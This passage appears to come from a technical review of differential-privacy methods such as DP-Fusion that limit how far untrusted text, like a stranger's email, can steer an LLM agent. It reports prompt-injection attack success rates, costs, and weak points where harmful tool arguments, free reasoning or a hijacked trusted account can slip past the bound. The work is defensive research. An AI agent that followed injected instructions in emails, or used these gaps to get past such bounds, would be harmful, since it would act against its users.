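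Thareja and colleagues conclude that DP-Fusion has the best trade-off of the methods they tested, but that isn't clear at high accuracy. In one setting, DP-Prompt, which clips the model's scores, reached 90% accuracy with an attack success rate of 56.7%, though its formal guarantee was practically meaningless.

They also ran a live-chat version, in which the model answered directly from the passage and DP-Fusion limited the influence of the marked text on the answer. Accuracy was 100% with the full passage, 47% with redaction, 52% at a limit of 0.01, 86% at 5 and 99% at 10. (Two attack figures in the published results appear to be swapped. The redacted passages have a success rate of 62.7% and the full ones 27.7%, the reverse of the figures elsewhere in the paper.)

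A limit of 5 on a single token restricts the right letter only if its baseline probability is below about 0.7%. Most of the 14 wrong answers at this limit therefore probably came from questions where the model was almost certain of a wrong letter when it saw only the redacted passage.

In the prompt-injection test described earlier, a limit of 5 reduced attack success from 51.2% to 0.2%. The two results are encouraging for protection against steering, because a limit can block an attacker's unusual phrase while still allowing a right answer that is already fairly likely. But the results come from different tasks, and, as noted earlier, a limit may not stop harmful actions that are already fairly likely.

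### Computing and access

Most of these methods run the model many times to produce one answer, and some need information that a commercial service may not provide.

| Method | Model runs | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| DP-Fusion | One per group plus one, for every token | Full next-token probabilities |
| Private PoEtry | One per example, for every token | Log-probabilities for every possible token |
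| Koga and colleagues | 31 to 51 for every token | The model's next token after a given partial answer |
| Tang and Wang | 80 complete answers and a final one | Text only |
| SparsePay-RAG | One for every token, plus one per retrieved document when the model is unsure | Full probabilities and the model's internal states |

If an agent writes 10,000 tokens with ten separately bounded passages in its context, DP-Fusion needs 110,000 runs for single tokens instead of 10,000.

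Customers can't use DP-Fusion with a model that returns only text. A list of the 20 most probable tokens wouldn't be enough either, because the tokens that contribute most to the divergence are often rare under the baseline. The company that serves the model could apply the method itself.

DP-Fusion and Private PoEtry (Romijnders et al.) can't use greedy decoding, so they also copy exact text less reliably. If the model gives each correct token in a 20-token file path a probability of 0.99, greedy decoding copies the path correctly every time, but sampling does so only 82% of the time. With DP-Fusion, a designer can lower the temperature of both distributions before blending them. The bound still holds, but unlikely tokens become even less likely under the baseline, so an email that calls for one of them loses more of its influence. Lowering the temperature after blending would break the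 bound.

### Small models and single answers

Most of the experiments used small models. Koga and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Thareja and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion. Private PoEtry's text experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion. Tang and Wang tested the largest model in the four papers, which had 32 billion. None of the papers tested a frontier model or an agent that had to complete a task over many steps.

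Results for one model may not carry over to another of similar size. When Thareja and colleagues replaced Qwen 2.5 7B with Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, a judge preferred the new model's paraphrases in 38% to 43% of comparisons at limits up to 0.1, but in only 17% to 29% at limits of 5 and 10.

Frontier models could do better because they make better guesses without the item and can do more with a few keywords. Long tasks are likely to be harder. If an agent has to copy one detail correctly at each of 20 steps and succeeds 95% of the time at each step, it has a 36% chance of completing the task. The total influence also grows with each new detail.

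### Limiting only some outputs

A designer could avoid some of these costs by applying the bound only to decisions that could do serious harm.

One option is to bound which tool the agent calls and leave the tool's arguments free. Suppose an email supplies a six-digit code for a web form, and the agent fills in the form in 90% of runs without the email. A bound of ε = 0.1 on the choice of tool barely affects this task, and the agent can copy the code perfectly. If the probability of calling a drive-wiping tool is one in a million without the email, the same bound keeps it below 1.2 in a million with the email.

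Bounding only the choice of tool does not protect against harmful tool arguments. An agent that often sends messages could send one to an attacker without using the messaging tool more often, so the designer would have to bound recipients, file paths and payment amounts as well. A useful email may also require a tool the agent rarely uses, and raising that tool's probability from 5% to 95% takes an ε of at least 2.9.

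Like uncounted reasoning, free arguments can hide the email's influence on the next choice of tool. To prevent this, the later baseline has to leave out everything the email could freely influence, which may remove information the agent needs.

A one-sided bound limits only increases in probability. Applied to every output, it still prevents the agent from copying the code, because a right answer is also an increase. Applied only to a list of harmful actions, it leaves the code alone. Software could enforce such a bound as follows:

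1. Draw an action from the distribution with the email.
2. If the action isn't on the list, carry it out.
3. If it is on the list, carry it out with probability min(1, e^ε · q/p), where p is its probability with the email and q its probability without it.
4. Otherwise, ask the user what to do.

In the inbox example from the first section, with ε = ln 2, the agent forwards the thread in 4% of runs, deletes the file in 2% and asks the user in 5%. It still archives in 30% and replies in 59%, as it would without any bound. The designer gives up secrecy, since a question to the user reveals something about the email. The designer also has to list the harmful actions in advance. The software must calculate the probability of the whole action, which is hard if the agent reasons before acting. As with free arguments, unrestricted text from one step can carry the email's influence into the next.

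Privacy researchers also use the name "one-sided differential privacy" for a definition that protects only records marked as sensitive. Selective differential privacy applies a similar idea to parts of a text, such as names or account numbers. DP-Fusion also protects only marked text, which preserves more of the document but leaves the rest without any guarantee. That can be reasonable when the author is honest and the goal is secrecy. To prevent steering, the designer has to mark a stranger's whole email, because an attacker will put the instruction in any text left unmarked.

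Different sources could also have different budgets, and DP-Fusion already accepts a separate limit for each group. Suppose 20 emails from strangers have ε = 0.1 each and three from colleagues have ε = 1 each. By the group rule, the strangers together can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, and all 23 senders together can raise it to at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Protection is weaker if an attacker takes over a colleague's account or a colleague quotes a stranger's message, because the untrusted text then gets an ε of 1. Some emails from less trusted senders also need a large budget. Verification codes come from automated addresses that are easy to imitate, so the email that needs an ε of 13.8 may come from a sender with a budget of 0.1.

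For the code, a narrow channel would work better than a larger budget. A separate model call could read the email and return exactly six digits, while the main agent never receives the rest. The email could then set the digits to any value, but noninterference would hold for the agent's other decisions as long as they don't depend on those digits. However, the designer has to know in advance that the agent will need a six-digit code, which isn't possible when the user asks it to deal with whatever is in the inbox.
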